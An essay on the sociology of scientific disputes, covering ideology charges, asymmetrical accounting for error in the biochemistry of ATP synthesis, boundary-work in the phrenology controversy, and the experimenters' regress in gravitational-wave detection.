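# How disagreeing research communities come to deny each other's scientific legitimacy

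## The difference between calling a rival wrong and calling a rival unscientific

Most disputes between researchers end or fade without either side doubting that the other was doing science. In some disputes, however, researchers on each side begin to explain the other side's position by its politics or moral outlook, describe their own position as what the evidence shows, and eventually stop treating the rival position as a scientific view. Sociologists have studied such disputes since the 1920s, first as part of the study of ideology and later as part of the study of science. The quarrel over sociobiology in the 1970s is a well-known possible example, and disputes among researchers who study the dangers of artificial intelligence are a recent one. To tell whether a dispute fits this pattern, one has to distinguish several accusations that sound alike.

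### Four replies to a colleague

In an invented case, a labour economist named Adler reports that a rise in the minimum wage in one province caused no job losses. Brandt, who works on the same question, tells her the result is wrong because the payroll file lists seasonal workers twice. Adler corrects the file and still finds no loss. Brandt then objects that she compared the province with its neighbour, where employers near the border had to raise their own pay to keep staff, so both places could have lost jobs together. Adler repeats the study with provinces further away and gets the same answer. Brandt now writes that Adler campaigned for the law and would have found no losses whatever the data looked like, and claims to have no such stake. Adler answers that Brandt has opposed every labour law of the past twenty years, and that she herself merely followed the payroll records. Brandt replies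 that Adler's work is campaigning, not economics, and refuses to go on discussing it as research.

The charge of error concerns one statement. Brandt names a fault, both of them can check the file, and Adler can either correct the fault or show that there is none. The charge of poor method covers every result Adler gets with that method, but she can still answer it by changing the method or by testing the old one on a case where both of them already know the truth. With either charge, Brandt still treats her as a colleague who may be mistaken.

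The charge of bias shifts the subject from the study to the person. This is harder to answer, because anything more that Adler produces comes from the person under suspicion. She can disclose her commitments and hand the data to someone who does not share them, and if that person gets the same result, the charge loses much of its force. She can also accuse her accuser of bias, as she did. Someone who badly wants a result to be true may still be right, so a known bias is a reason to check a study more carefully, but it is no guide to what the check will find.

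Brandt's last letter contains a denial of legitimacy, which is the claim that a rival position is unscientific rather than wrong. Adler cannot answer it with a new comparison, because Brandt would see that only as more campaigning. She can argue with him about what counts as economics (sociologists call such arguments boundary-work), or she can bypass him and appeal to editors, funders and the public. By this definition, a denial of legitimacy can be correct, since some work that people present as research is not research.

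Brandt's remark about the campaign is also an ideology charge, which explains a rival's scientific position by political, moral or group commitments instead of evidence. If he had written that Adler wanted a promotion, he would have accused her of bias but not of ideology. When Adler made an ideology charge against him in return, the dispute became one of mutual attribution, in which each side makes the charge against the other and claims neutrality for itself. Two economists who tell each other "we both have politics, so let us see whose estimate holds up" are trading ideology charges, but this is not mutual attribution because neither claims to be neutral. Adler and Brandt both claim neutrality, and the habit of explaining one's own belief by the data and the rival's by something else is called asymmetrical accounting for error.

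Researchers can accuse a rival of ideological bias without calling the rival's work unscientific. Brandt could have held that Adler's politics led her to a false but scientific conclusion. Critics also sometimes call a theory unscientific without alleging ideological bias, as when a physicist dismisses it as untestable.

### Rivalry, fraud and disputes with the public

Hostility alone is poor evidence that one school denies another's scientific legitimacy. *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, by the sociologist Randall Collins (2002), opens with a quoted passage that treats schools of thought as ordinary social groups, with leaders and followers, flags and battle cries, and antagonisms that belong to the general sociology of party warfare. If that is right, we should expect hostility between schools even when they accept each other as scientific. Newton and Leibniz fought over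 which of them had invented the calculus, and their quarrel made sense only because both thought it was a worthwhile invention.

To allege fraud is to claim that someone knowingly fabricated or altered data. Notebooks and raw files can settle the question, and accuser and accused both accept the rule against fabrication. Someone who accuses a rival of ideology, by contrast, can grant that the rival is sincere. In live disputes, though, people make these accusations together. In a 1995 handbook chapter on scientific controversies, the social scientist Brian Martin describes the dispute over vitamin C and cancer. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, and Ewan Cameron, a Scottish surgeon, claimed that doses of ten grams or more a day could control the disease or ease its symptoms. Cancer specialists at the Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. The argument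 lasted more than twenty years and included charges of bias, fraud and misrepresentation, as well as fights over publication and funding. Anyone counting ideology charges in such a record has to separate them from the other accusations one at a time.

Martin's other main case is fluoridation, the addition of fluoride to public water supplies to reduce tooth decay. The United States Public Health Service and the American Dental Association have backed it since the early 1950s. Many local citizens' groups have opposed it, with the open support of a minority of scientists and dentists. Saying that a residents' committee is not a scientific body does not deny legitimacy in the sense defined above, and part of the committee's objection is ethical, since it rejects compulsory medication. But the dissenting dentists are trained and make claims about safety and effectiveness, so a colleague who calls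 their view unscientific is denying its legitimacy in the full sense. The denial can be mutual only if both camps include researchers.

### Mannheim's two conceptions of ideology

The word "ideology" has itself changed in this way. The literary theorist Terry Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, recounts that the French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined it in a prison cell during the Reign of Terror as the name for a new science of ideas. Napoleon later turned on Tracy's circle, called them dreamers and windbags, and made "ideologue" a term of abuse. He even blamed them for his defeat in Russia. Tracy's circle believed they were founding a science of the mind, yet they were among the first to have their work dismissed as idle speculation under this label.

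The sociologist Karl Mannheim distinguished two modern meanings of "ideology" in *Ideology and Utopia* (1929, in English 1936), which Eagleton's volume reprints in part. Under the particular conception of ideology, one suspects that some of an opponent's assertions disguise a situation that the opponent has an interest in not recognizing. This suspicion is psychological and presupposes that both parties accept the same tests of validity, so, Mannheim wrote, it "does not go so far as to exclude him from discussion". Mannheim was not quite consistent about whether this conception covers deliberate lies. His definition includes them, but his history of the idea places ideology midway between a lie and an error, as a distortion that the person does not intend.

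The total conception covers the opponent's whole outlook, including the concepts he thinks with. Someone who applies it need not allege a hidden motive, only that people in a certain social position think in a certain way and that their categories are a product of that position. Mannheim had in mind the thought of an age or a class, which no single member holds in full.

In the economists' case, the particular charge is that Adler found no job losses because she campaigned for the law. In the total version, Brandt would say that people from the labour movement see powerful employers and powerless workers everywhere, and that nobody who thinks in those terms can even describe a market. An outsider's re-analysis would do much to answer the particular charge but little to answer the total one, because Brandt has already explained the concepts Adler would use to state the result as products of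 her social position. A charge of bias can therefore come close to a denial of legitimacy simply by widening from one claim to a way of thinking.

Mannheim thought that parties who live in the same world, like two warring feudal cliques, attack each other's beliefs. In his view, they try to destroy each other's intellectual foundations only when their basic values are fundamentally different, as those of the rising bourgeoisie were from those of the feudal order. It is far from obvious whether this applies to two groups of researchers who may have attended the same universities.

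Mannheim did not intend the total conception as a weapon. As the *Précis of Mannheim's Ideology and Utopia* explains, he separated a special form, in which the analyst treats only the adversary's thought as ideological, from a general form, in which the analyst treats every point of view that way, including his own. Marxists had made the special form central to class analysis, and by Mannheim's time every group was using it against all the others. In mutual attribution, two groups each apply this analysis to the other but not to themselves. The general form has a different problem, usually discussed as Mannheim's paradox, which is that an analysis that finds all thought ideological must also count itself as ideological.

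### What happens to the evidence

The American sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972) that conflict leads to "a total functionalizing of thought", in which people interpret ideas only through their alleged social, economic, political or psychological sources and functions. He had already worked out the steps in the 1940s. Groups drift apart until their differences outweigh what they once had in common, and each comes to distrust the other. When a person distrusts a statement enough, or finds it absurd enough, he stops asking whether it is true and asks how anyone could come to say it. He finds the answer in interests, unwitting motives or social position, while members of the other group explain his statements in the same way.

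Mannheim sorted accusations by how much of the opponent's thought they cover. Merton observed that people stop asking whether an opponent's view is true, and this can be checked in a text. A critic functionalizes a rival's view by explaining why the rival holds it instead of examining the rival's evidence. A critic who does both has not functionalized the view, however insulting the explanation may be.

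Most of Merton's article deals with a related claim, which he called the Insider doctrine. In a polarized society, members of a group tend to say that only they can know certain things and that outsiders are structurally incapable of knowing them. Defenders of the opposing Outsider doctrine say that people detached from a group can see what its members cannot. Merton's chief example was the call for a "black social science", which he took as the model for similar doctrines based on sex, age, religion or nationality. He objected that everyone occupies many statuses at once, so a doctrine based on only one is unstable. The objection applies equally to a charge of ideology that infers a scientist's conclusions from their membership of one camp. Adler, for example, is a campaigner, but she is also an economist with a reputation to lose if her numbers are wrong.

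Merton wrote about whole societies in conflict. It is plausible that researchers in a quarrelling field behave the same way, but that claim needs separate evidence.

### The sociology of error and the symmetry principle

Scholars who study disputes from outside can be as one-sided as the participants. Martin describes an approach, which he labels positivist, in which the social scientist adopts the view of the scientific majority and then asks why anyone still rejects it, a practice known as the "sociology of error". In the case of fluoridation, the scholar assumes that the measure is safe and effective, and explains the opposition by alienation, demography or confusion. According to Martin, dozens of studies fit that model. The researchers do not ask why supporters of fluoridation hold their view, because the evidence seems explanation enough. Martin adds that explaining the critics' views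 by psychology or politics lowers the critics' legitimacy, so the scholar in practice supports the orthodox side.

Some philosophers defended Larry Laudan's "arationality assumption", by which sociologists may explain a belief only when its rational merits don't explain it. In *Vindicating Science*, Maarten Boudry and Massimo Pigliucci find the same assumption in everyday thinking. Nobody wonders why a neighbour believes that dolphins are mammals, but if he believes that Elvis is still alive, people want to know who told him so. Conversely, when someone gives a social explanation of a belief, listeners suppose that he is dismissing it. This partly explains why "you think that because of your politics" works as a put-down in a scientific argument, although it contains no objection to the belief itself.

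David Bloor, a sociologist at Edinburgh, proposed a different rule in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1991), first published in 1976. Under his symmetry principle, investigators must explain beliefs held to be true and beliefs held to be false by the same kinds of cause. Bloor compared the sociologist to a physiologist, who has to explain healthy organisms as well as sick ones, and to a student of mechanics, who has to explain why some bridges stand as well as why others fall. He wanted the rule to apply to sociology too. His case study in the book is the debate between the philosophers Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn, which he links to the opposition between Enlightenment and Romantic ideologies. He thus explains both positions by ideology, and under his rule that explanation alone refutes neither.

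A symmetrical account of the vitamin C dispute would cover the Mayo Clinic as well as Pauling. In Martin's sketch of such an account, the Mayo researchers designed their trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug ought to work and disregarded the clinical practice of Pauling's side. Even if all of that is true, the trials' negative results could still be sound.

Critics have attacked the symmetry principle for decades, in part because some sociologists went further than it requires. Boudry and Pigliucci quote Harry Collins, who concluded that nature plays little or no part in what scientists count as knowledge. One can reject that claim and keep a modest version of symmetry. Boudry and Pigliucci fault both the radical sociologists and the defenders of science for setting the social against the rational. Every belief has a causal history, they argue, and having social causes does not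 make a belief any less entitled to count as knowledge. Contact with good evidence can be one of the causes, and people who turn out to be wrong have often had some of that too. Martin raises a more practical difficulty. When an analyst treats a strong side and a weak side alike, the weak side gains credibility it would otherwise lack, so even-handed treatment is not neutral in its effects.

The modest version is enough for studying mutual accusations. Anyone who asks why Brandt holds his view must ask the same about Adler and allow the same range of answers for both.

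### What one would have to observe

A claim that two research communities are in a state of mutual attribution is testable if it commits the person making it to four observations.

1. Members of each community, in print or in interviews, explain a scientific position of the other community by political, moral or group commitments.
2. The same people describe their own position on that question as what the evidence shows, and give no matching account of their own commitments.
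3. Both kinds of statement turn up regularly in a fair sample of each community, and not only among its most quotable members.
4. People make the ideology charge more often against the rival camp than against colleagues in their own camp with whom they disagree.

It is easy to forget to compare what researchers say about rivals with what they say about colleagues. In a field where everyone accuses everyone of having an agenda, the accusations would reflect the field's manners and would be little evidence of its division into camps. Sampling also matters, because a dozen angry sentences from well-known people can make any two groups look like enemies. Whoever sorts the statements has to apply one rule to both sides, preferably with names and affiliations removed. Otherwise the sorter may treat similar sentences as accusations when they come from one camp and as fair descriptions when they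 come from the other.

The claim would be weaker if only one side made the charges, if the people making them conceded that values shape their own work too, or if most of the charges came from journalists and activists while the researchers themselves kept arguing about data.

Showing that two research communities deny each other's scientific legitimacy takes more than showing that they disagree. Stronger evidence would include statements that the rival's work is not science, and texts that explain the rival's motives instead of discussing its evidence. Conduct is weaker evidence, because researchers who never cite or review each other may regard each other as frauds, as fools, or as people who work on a different subject. Unless they give their reasons somewhere, an absence of citations shows that the communities are distant but not why.

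## How scientists explain their own beliefs and their rivals' errors

The term "asymmetrical accounting for error" comes from a study of biochemists by the sociologists Nigel Gilbert and Michael Mulkay. In *Opening Pandora's Box* (1984), they recall that a scientist friend showed them a letter whose tone suggested a fierce controversy in one area of biochemistry. They set out to learn what had actually happened, but the scientists they visited in Britain and the United States gave them quite different accounts, each of which sounded convincing. So they asked instead how scientists construct such accounts. They published the argument about error as a journal article in 1982 and then as a chapter of the book.

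### The dispute over how cells make ATP

Cells carry and briefly store energy in a molecule called ATP. Making ATP from a smaller molecule, ADP, and phosphate takes energy. In animals this happens in the mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell, where a series of reactions called the respiratory chain supplies the energy. The process is called oxidative phosphorylation. In the early 1950s nobody knew how the energy got from the respiratory chain to the ATP.

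In the chapter *A possible history of the field*, Gilbert and Mulkay outline the dispute, offering their account as only one possible version. A biochemist they call Fennell proposed that the respiratory chain produces a high-energy chemical, the "intermediate", which passes its energy to ATP. Laboratories searched for it for years, but every claimed discovery proved false. In 1961 a British scientist they call Spencer suggested that the intermediate did not exist. On his chemiosmotic theory, the respiratory chain moves protons across a membrane inside the mitochondrion. The protons build up on one side, and their flow back supplies the energy for ATP. Most American laboratories ignored or disbelieved the theory in the 1960s. By the late 1970s most people in the field accepted the general idea, although researchers still argued about how many protons crossed the membrane. Spencer won the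 Nobel Prize in 1978.

Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed 34 scientists, about half of the British and American researchers who had published regularly on the subject. They taped and transcribed every interview, which lasted two and a half to three hours on average. They also collected some 400 research articles, the relevant parts of about 30 textbooks, and letters that leading figures had circulated privately. They gave everyone in the book a pseudonym, and changed it again where a reader might have traced a passage to its speaker. They admitted that anyone who knew the field would recognise Spencer. Robinson (1986) identifies him as Peter Mitchell in *Appreciating Key Experiments*.

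### Research papers and interviews

In this study, a repertoire is a set of expressions that speakers use to give one kind of account. Speakers using the empiricist repertoire describe a scientist's actions and beliefs as following from the natural world, so that any competent colleague would have done and thought the same. In the contingent repertoire, they describe those actions and beliefs as depending on the particular scientist, who might have thought otherwise after training elsewhere or with different friends.

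Gilbert and Mulkay drew the distinction by comparing published papers with interviews with the papers' main authors, as they describe in *Contexts of scientific discourse*. Leman, one of these authors, wrote in an introduction that recent results from several laboratories suggested a new model of how ATP forms, and he proposed a critical test of it. In the interview, he said that the head of his laboratory had pulled him out of a seminar to explain the idea and convinced him in about thirty seconds. Leman felt at once that it must be right, and they designed experiments to support it. Those experiments produced the results that, according to the paper, had suggested the model. The "several laboratories" seem to have been two, and Leman had worked in one of them.

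Another author, Spender, reported in the usual flat style that he kept his mitochondria in a solution of mannitol. He told the interviewer that somebody in Japan had used mannitol ten years earlier and he had seen no good reason to change the recipe. He said that writing down how to do an experiment was like trying to describe how to beat an egg.

Neither man thought he was admitting to bad science. Researchers often describe their own laboratory work in contingent terms without thinking less of it. These terms become an accusation when speakers use them only for other people's beliefs.

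### Supporters and opponents explain each other

In *Accounting for error*, Gilbert and Mulkay collected passages in which a scientist calls a colleague's theory mistaken and explains why the colleague believed it. Both supporters and opponents of Spencer produced such passages, sometimes naming each other.

Miller supported the theory. He said he had no axe to grind and no theoretical reputation to protect, so it was "very easy to go the way the evidence seems to point". He thought Fennell and Gowan, an eminent American biochemist, were psychologically reluctant to follow someone else's strange new idea because they had many publications and a lot invested in the field, and that Pugh, another American, was still reluctant.

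Grant, also a supporter of Spencer's theory, remembered hearing Fennell lecture against it and getting angry at what he considered a load of nonsense. He said Fennell had built his career on opposing the theory, and that forceful people like Fennell did not really understand the simple thermodynamics. Grant also said Fennell had since come round to Spencer's view, which, if true, means Fennell's career was less of an obstacle than Grant implied.

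Pugh, whom Miller had described as reluctant, rejected the theory and had one of his own. He said that no evidence for Spencer's model would survive close examination. The model requires a voltage across the membrane, and a colleague called Ditchburn had looked for that voltage for fifteen years, adding every control his critics asked for, and had never found it. Pugh said of the many people who believed the model, "It's like religion," and explained that they believed because their fathers and mothers had.

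Gowan began by saying that he was a good friend of Spencer's and would just give the facts as he saw them. He thought the theory owed much of its success to the little grey books in which Spencer had set it out. They were comprehensive and well written, and no referee had reviewed them. Students who read them created "an aura of fact, when there might not have been fact". Gowan singled out a British group, Richardson, Crosskey and Burridge, who in his view had promoted the theory without asking whether it was right and had accepted incorrect proton measurements.

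Crosskey called Gowan a brilliant man who could have understood the theory but would not make the effort because of his earlier prejudices. Burridge said that Gowan disliked the theory so much that he never thought through its consequences. Each side accused the other of accepting or rejecting a theory without examining it, and each believed that its own members had followed the experiments.

Gilbert and Mulkay find the same steps in all these accounts. The speaker presents his own view as what experiments show. He then has to explain why competent colleagues disagree if the experiments are so clear, and he attributes their error to something other than experiments. Because he names no such influence on his own belief, having one begins to look like a sign of error, and the rival view no longer counts as science. One scientist, Southgate, stated this conclusion explicitly. After calling the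 researchers at a certain university too dogmatic to accept clear experimental facts, he added, "that's no way to do science".

The biochemists blamed their rivals' errors on dogmatism, strong personalities, stupidity, laziness, fear of losing grants and threats to status. Barton explained one scientist's disbelief by saying that he had grown up with the chemical theory and was a great friend of another American biochemist, and that "it was America anyway". Carless joked that a rival had a hearing problem every time Carless asked him a question at a meeting. These are mostly charges of bias rather than ideology. Barton's remark and Pugh's comparison with religion come closest to a charge of ideology because they appeal to group loyalty, but nobody in the chapter attributes a colleague's view of ATP to politics.

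The speakers left out ordinary scientific reasons why someone might have disagreed with them. John Prebble notes that Mitchell had no experimental support for any of his theory's three central postulates when he published it in 1961. A biochemist could therefore have doubted it that year without being prejudiced or protecting a career. This explanation applies less well to doubts in the 1970s, when the theory's supporters had experiments to cite.

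### Verdict first, explanation afterwards

Perhaps Gowan really was prejudiced. Gilbert and Mulkay reply that the accounts cannot all be taken at face value, because together they would make almost every contributor to the field scientifically incompetent and subject to non-scientific influences. This argument is only half convincing. It would be strange if everyone in a successful field were incompetent, but it is quite possible that everyone was somewhat attached to his own theory. If so, the accusations may often have been accurate about the accused, and the accusers' mistake was to exempt themselves.

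Better evidence comes from scientists who explained a colleague's views differently depending on whether they agreed with them. Wisbech, an inorganic chemist, had a theory that resembled Spencer's in its central idea but differed in most details. When discussing the differences, he described Spencer as an extremely naive man who did not understand the thermodynamic problem and could not be bothered with the chemistry. When discussing the shared idea, he said that Spencer's experiments had shown it to be basically correct, and that its opponents had not wanted it to be true because it affected their status. According to Gilbert and Mulkay, a single speaker's accounts could vary like this within a few minutes.

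Roberts did not yet know who was right about the number of protons, so he prepared an explanation for each outcome. He would say that Spencer's critics had rushed into experiments and overlooked small technical matters if Spencer was right, and that Spencer's intuition had misled him if he was wrong. Once he knew the number of protons, Roberts could choose between these explanations without learning anything more about anyone's character. An explanation chosen this way adds no evidence about who is right, because the speaker chose it based on his opinion of who is right.

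Gilbert and Mulkay counted 65 accounts of error and correct belief in the 34 transcripts. Sixty were asymmetrical, and at most five were symmetrical. They do not break the count down by speaker, so some talkative scientists may have contributed several. They counted an account only if the speaker both called someone mistaken and explained the mistake, so the figures do not measure how often scientists disagree without commenting on the other person's motives.

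Beamish came closest to an even-handed account. Describing his disagreement with Spencer about an experiment, he said that each side had evidence the other did not accept, and that each thought the other was emotionally involved in the answer. Yet he could not see how Spencer could fail to accept that Beamish's experiments were right, and he suspected that Spencer had the same problem with him. Another speaker, Hargreaves, complained of strong individuals who interpret everything by their own theories, and added, to general laughter, that those were "the other guys, not us". He then went back to complaining about people who bend the data. It seems that scientists can recognize, and even joke about, their habit of seeing error only in their rivals and still continue it.

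### The truth will out device

When a scientist explains an error, he keeps the two repertoires apart by applying one to himself and the other to his rival. He gets into difficulty when he applies both to the same thing, such as science as a whole, because if charm and friendship influence what scientists accept, they may have influenced what he accepts. In *The truth will out*, Gilbert and Mulkay describe how scientists deal with this difficulty.

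Richardson, a supporter of Spencer, began by recommending the theory that needs the fewest hypotheses. He wavered on whether this rule guarantees the right answer, then said it would be dishonest to claim that science works that way. He said he had relied heavily on intuition and on his sense of which colleagues were honest and capable, and that people at meetings listened to some speakers and not others, partly because of charisma. After a pause, he concluded that science is structured so that only the facts matter in the end.

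Gilbert and Mulkay call this the "truth will out" device. The speaker applies the two repertoires to different periods. Personality may sway scientists for a while, but evidence accumulates until everyone can tell which beliefs rested on it and which on personality. Barton used the device when he agreed that experimental evidence "at the end of the day solves everything", and he agreed so readily that everyone in the room laughed.

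Scientists whose views have not prevailed can also use the device. Hawkins rejected all the existing theories. He complained that the same people met fifteen times a year to play politics and talk theories when they should have been doing experiments. He said that ninety per cent of the field had once believed in the chemical theory and ninety per cent now believed in Spencer's, and that neither majority proved anything. But he had great faith that the facts would eventually prevail. Barton could say that the truth had already come out, while Hawkins could say that it had not come out yet. Since each speaker decides when the truth comes out, nothing that happens in the field by a given year can count against him.

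The device is much rarer than asymmetrical accounting. Gilbert and Mulkay found ten cases, from nine of the 34 scientists, and one of them does not quite fit. In it, Cookson was explaining his own mistakes. He had once written that Spencer's theory was impossible to disprove, and a rival had later overturned a finding from Cookson's laboratory. Elsewhere in the interview he said that the evidence alone had converted him to Spencer's theory, but when discussing his mistakes he said that truth is "simply what most people are willing to believe today". If truth is only current opinion, Cookson had not really been wrong at the time, but he could not also claim that the facts would win in the end.

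Gilbert and Mulkay conclude that scientists create the gradual separation of fact from personality in the way they talk, and that it is not a feature of research itself. This goes further than their method allows, because they decline to treat interviews as evidence of what happened in laboratories. They therefore cannot use interviews to show that evidence did not gradually settle the matter. A scientist who says that it did may be right, even if the explanation is also a convenient device.

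Robinson, a pharmacologist, made a similar complaint about a companion article on "key experiments". He accused Gilbert and Mulkay of inferring from scientists' conflicting answers that the idea of a key experiment is meaningless. He cited as a counterexample the acid-bath experiment of 1966, in which André Jagendorf and Ernest Uribe got spinach chloroplasts to make ATP without light. Robinson argued that biochemists' reaction at the time shows that the result was pivotal. He also traced the sociologists' "nihilism" to a failure to understand the science, the same failure that Crosskey and Burridge had attributed to Gowan. But besides explaining his opponents' error, Robinson gave evidence about the experiment and the response to it, which anyone can check.

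### Chemists without a political quarrel

The biochemists disagreed about protons, a subject with no obvious link to politics. They had careers, grants and a Nobel Prize at stake, but they did not divide into left and right, and they still explained each other's errors in this way. So when researchers in a politically charged field attribute their rivals' views to bias and their own to the data, politics need not be the reason. Psychologists have found related habits in laboratory experiments with non-scientists.

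An asymmetrical account also does not have to break up a field. Gilbert and Mulkay write that such accounts remove the rival's belief from the realm of scientific legitimacy. This describes the passages fairly, but the biochemists did not act as though their rivals' beliefs were illegitimate. Pugh and Gowan gave experimental objections alongside their remarks about religion and grey books. Young British supporters of Spencer went to work in Gowan's laboratory, and a scientist who worked in one American laboratory said its director always invited people who opposed him. Gowan's experiments against the theory were good enough that both camps had to do considerable further work before most people discounted them. Asymmetrical accounts alone therefore do not explain why some communities stop answering each other altogether.

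The interviews may have encouraged these accounts. Gilbert and Mulkay, two sociologists interested in controversy, asked scientists to look back over a long dispute with no opponent present to object. They acknowledge that this probably makes accounts of error more frequent in interviews than elsewhere, though they found no link between such accounts and the wording of the questions or the side a speaker took. They also give a few examples from outside the interviews. One scientist, replying to a vaguely worded request for an interview, complained that referees who supported Spencer had turned down his manuscript, and that many ordinary biochemists accepted the theory because they would not admit they did not understand it. A colleague confirmed that he talked this way about the referees to other scientists. A leading figure in the field, who considered an older theory patently inadequate,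 attributed its popularity to "interesting psychological reasons" in a historical article for fellow experts.

This is thin evidence about how scientists talk among themselves, and Gilbert and Mulkay say that more recordings are needed. Mulkay writes in *Talking Together* that Spencer invited him late in 1982 to observe a small meeting of researchers in the field, and that he declined. Other researchers have since studied recorded talk at psychology conferences, but mainly to see how psychologists describe the practical uses of theory.

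Even perfect recordings would not reveal why scientists believed what they did. In *Scientists' discourse as a topic*, Gilbert and Mulkay criticise Marlan Blissett's earlier study of an overlapping group of scientists. Blissett had collected statements that science is political and concluded that it is, whereas Gilbert and Mulkay treat such statements as something to explain. Some sociologists objected that experienced researchers learn to tell good accounts from bad ones, much as anyone can see that an interview transcript is more informative about science than a page from the telephone directory. Gilbert and Mulkay replied that choosing between two plausible transcripts is much harder than ruling out the directory. To dismiss one scientist's testimony as the product of rivalry, they argued, a sociologist must first establish the rivalry from other testimony that is just as variable.

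They were less consistent about what should follow. In *Pandora's bequest*, the book's last chapter, they write that the analysis of talk must come before the analysis of action and belief, and might even replace it. Shapin, in *Talking History*, quotes a more modest proposal they made to historians, who could carry on as usual and study participants' talk as a "supplementary goal". The modest version is easier to defend, because someone who wants to know why Gowan resisted the theory can still consult his notebooks, his letters and the experiments available to him at the time. The interviews only give that person a reason not to settle the question by asking Crosskey.

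Ullica Segerstråle later used the finding in her study of the sociobiology dispute, where the accusations were openly political. In such a dispute, treating both sides' rhetoric alike can itself provoke accusations. *Reading Biology*, the conclusion to a study of biologists' writing, reports that when its author declined to treat sociobiologists' rhetoric as essentially different from their critics', several readers suggested he was ceding ground to right-wing, sexist or racist views.

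## How each side draws the border of science to leave the other out

A biochemist who told an interviewer that his rivals' dogmatism was no way to do science could not stop them from publishing. To exclude them, he would have had to convince editors, universities or funders that their work was not science, and for that he needed a description of science that their work did not fit. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the American sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) called making such descriptions boundary-work. In his definition, scientists attribute selected characteristics to science, such as a method or a set of values, to draw a social boundary that leaves some other activity outside. Philosophers had long argued about whether science has a unique essence. Gieryn pointed out that administrators draw the line every day anyway, when they put chemistry on a curriculum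 and leave out alchemy, and that jobs, money and authority depend on where they draw it.

### Phrenology in Edinburgh

Phrenology began in the late eighteenth century with the physician and anatomist Franz Joseph Gall. He held that the brain is the organ of the mind, that it has a separate organ for each faculty, such as benevolence or a sense of number, and that a larger organ means a stronger faculty. His followers claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. Phrenology's most vocal advocate in Edinburgh was George Combe, whom the public regarded as a legitimate man of science until at least 1820. The anatomists at the city's medical school thought phrenology was absurd.

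According to Gieryn, phrenologists and anatomists disagreed about what science is for, how scientists test a theory, and who may judge the result. The phrenologist Combe thought that phrenology could settle religious and political questions, and phrenologists explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration". The anatomists accused the phrenologists of ideology, saying that these ambitions had corrupted their judgment of evidence.

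The phrenologist Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton tested this by taking measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that Hamilton's exact figures were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, which relied on the feel of the skull. Hamilton concluded that it was pointless to argue about a law that defined no phenomena.

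Hamilton also challenged Combe to name one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that the experts had shown their contempt for it and could not judge it dispassionately. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo, Harvey and Newton, whose discoveries the experts of their day had also rejected. Each side said the other was too prejudiced to judge, and described science in a way that included its own work.

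The anatomists won their dispute with the phrenologists. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, and the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls. The Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely discussed phrenologists' claims, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let Combe form a section. Physiologists later took up some of Gall's ideas without accepting Combe as one of them.

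Gieryn explains the anatomists' campaign mainly by their interests. Phrenology threatened their reputations and the authority of experts, and its religious claims might have turned the churches against science in general. Much of this explanation is plausible, though some of it is conjecture. The anatomists had also dissected a great many brains, and even an analyst who follows the symmetry principle can count that experience among the causes of their opinion.

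### Tyndall's two descriptions of science

The physicist John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London, wanted more public money for Victorian scientists and more room for science in education. The churches had authority on questions about nature and over the curriculum, and many people believed that self-taught engineers had made the Industrial Revolution without help from scientists. Tyndall described science differently depending on which obstacle he was addressing.

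Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he contrasted it with religion. He said that it improved people's material lives, and that scientists checked every theory against observed facts while theologians resented any attempt to verify theirs. When he contrasted science with engineering, he called it theoretical and pure. A brewer, he said, knew from long experience the conditions under which beer turned out well but not the reasons, whereas a scientist looked for the unseen causes behind the facts. When asked what use such work was, he replied by asking what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had.

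Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, because science is both empirical and theoretical, and Tyndall only chose which side to emphasize. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences did something similar in 1982, when officials wanted to restrict scientific communication for fear of helping the Soviet military. The panel separated basic university research from technology when it argued against the restrictions, but stressed how much basic research contributed to technology when it argued for funding. Someone who says that a rival's work lacks the defining feature of science might therefore name a different feature against a different rival.

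### The experimenters' regress

In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. His detectors were heavy aluminium bars that should vibrate slightly when a wave passes. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. The British sociologist Harry Collins began interviewing the physicists in 1972. He found a four-step problem that he named the experimenters' regress.

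1. A laboratory that finds no waves may have shown that there are none to find, or it may have built a poor detector.
2. Experimenters rely on skills that they cannot fully write down, so nobody can certify a detector by checking it against a recipe. People usually find out whether an instrument works by trying it where they know the answer, as they might test a thermometer in boiling water.
3. The right answer for a gravitational-wave detector depends on whether detectable waves reach the Earth, and the experiment was supposed to find that out.
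4. Physicists therefore need to know whether there are waves before they can tell good detectors from bad ones, and they need a good detector before they can know whether there are waves.

On this reasoning, more experiments cannot end the dispute, because each side can call the other's experiments incompetent. Collins (2018) writes in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that negative results alone did not discredit Weber's claims, and that certain scientists also worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent. Collins (2011) recalls in an interview that by about 1975 nobody believed Weber had seen gravitational waves, although Weber never changed his mind before his death in 2000.

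The weak point is the second step. Collins's book *Changing Order* (1985), in a passage quoted on a University of Pittsburgh page, defines a working apparatus by its ability to help produce the proper outcome and adds, "Other indicators cannot be found." The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin rejected this view in *How to Avoid the Experimenters' Regress* (1999), and the Weber case offers good evidence for his position. Physicists could test a detector by sending an electrical pulse of known strength into the bar and seeing how well it registered. In notes on a Cardiff University site, Collins remarks that Weber could have supported his case for longer if he had refused to accept this kind of calibration. Weber could have said, for example, that a gravitational wave might affect the bar differently. Critics also found mistakes that anyone could recognize without knowing whether the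 waves existed. Weber had reported simultaneous signals in two sets of data that turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. According to an account in Nautilus, the critics' results were far more credible than Weber's. Physicists therefore had more ways to judge Weber's results than the four steps allow, though someone stubborn enough could always have reopened the argument.

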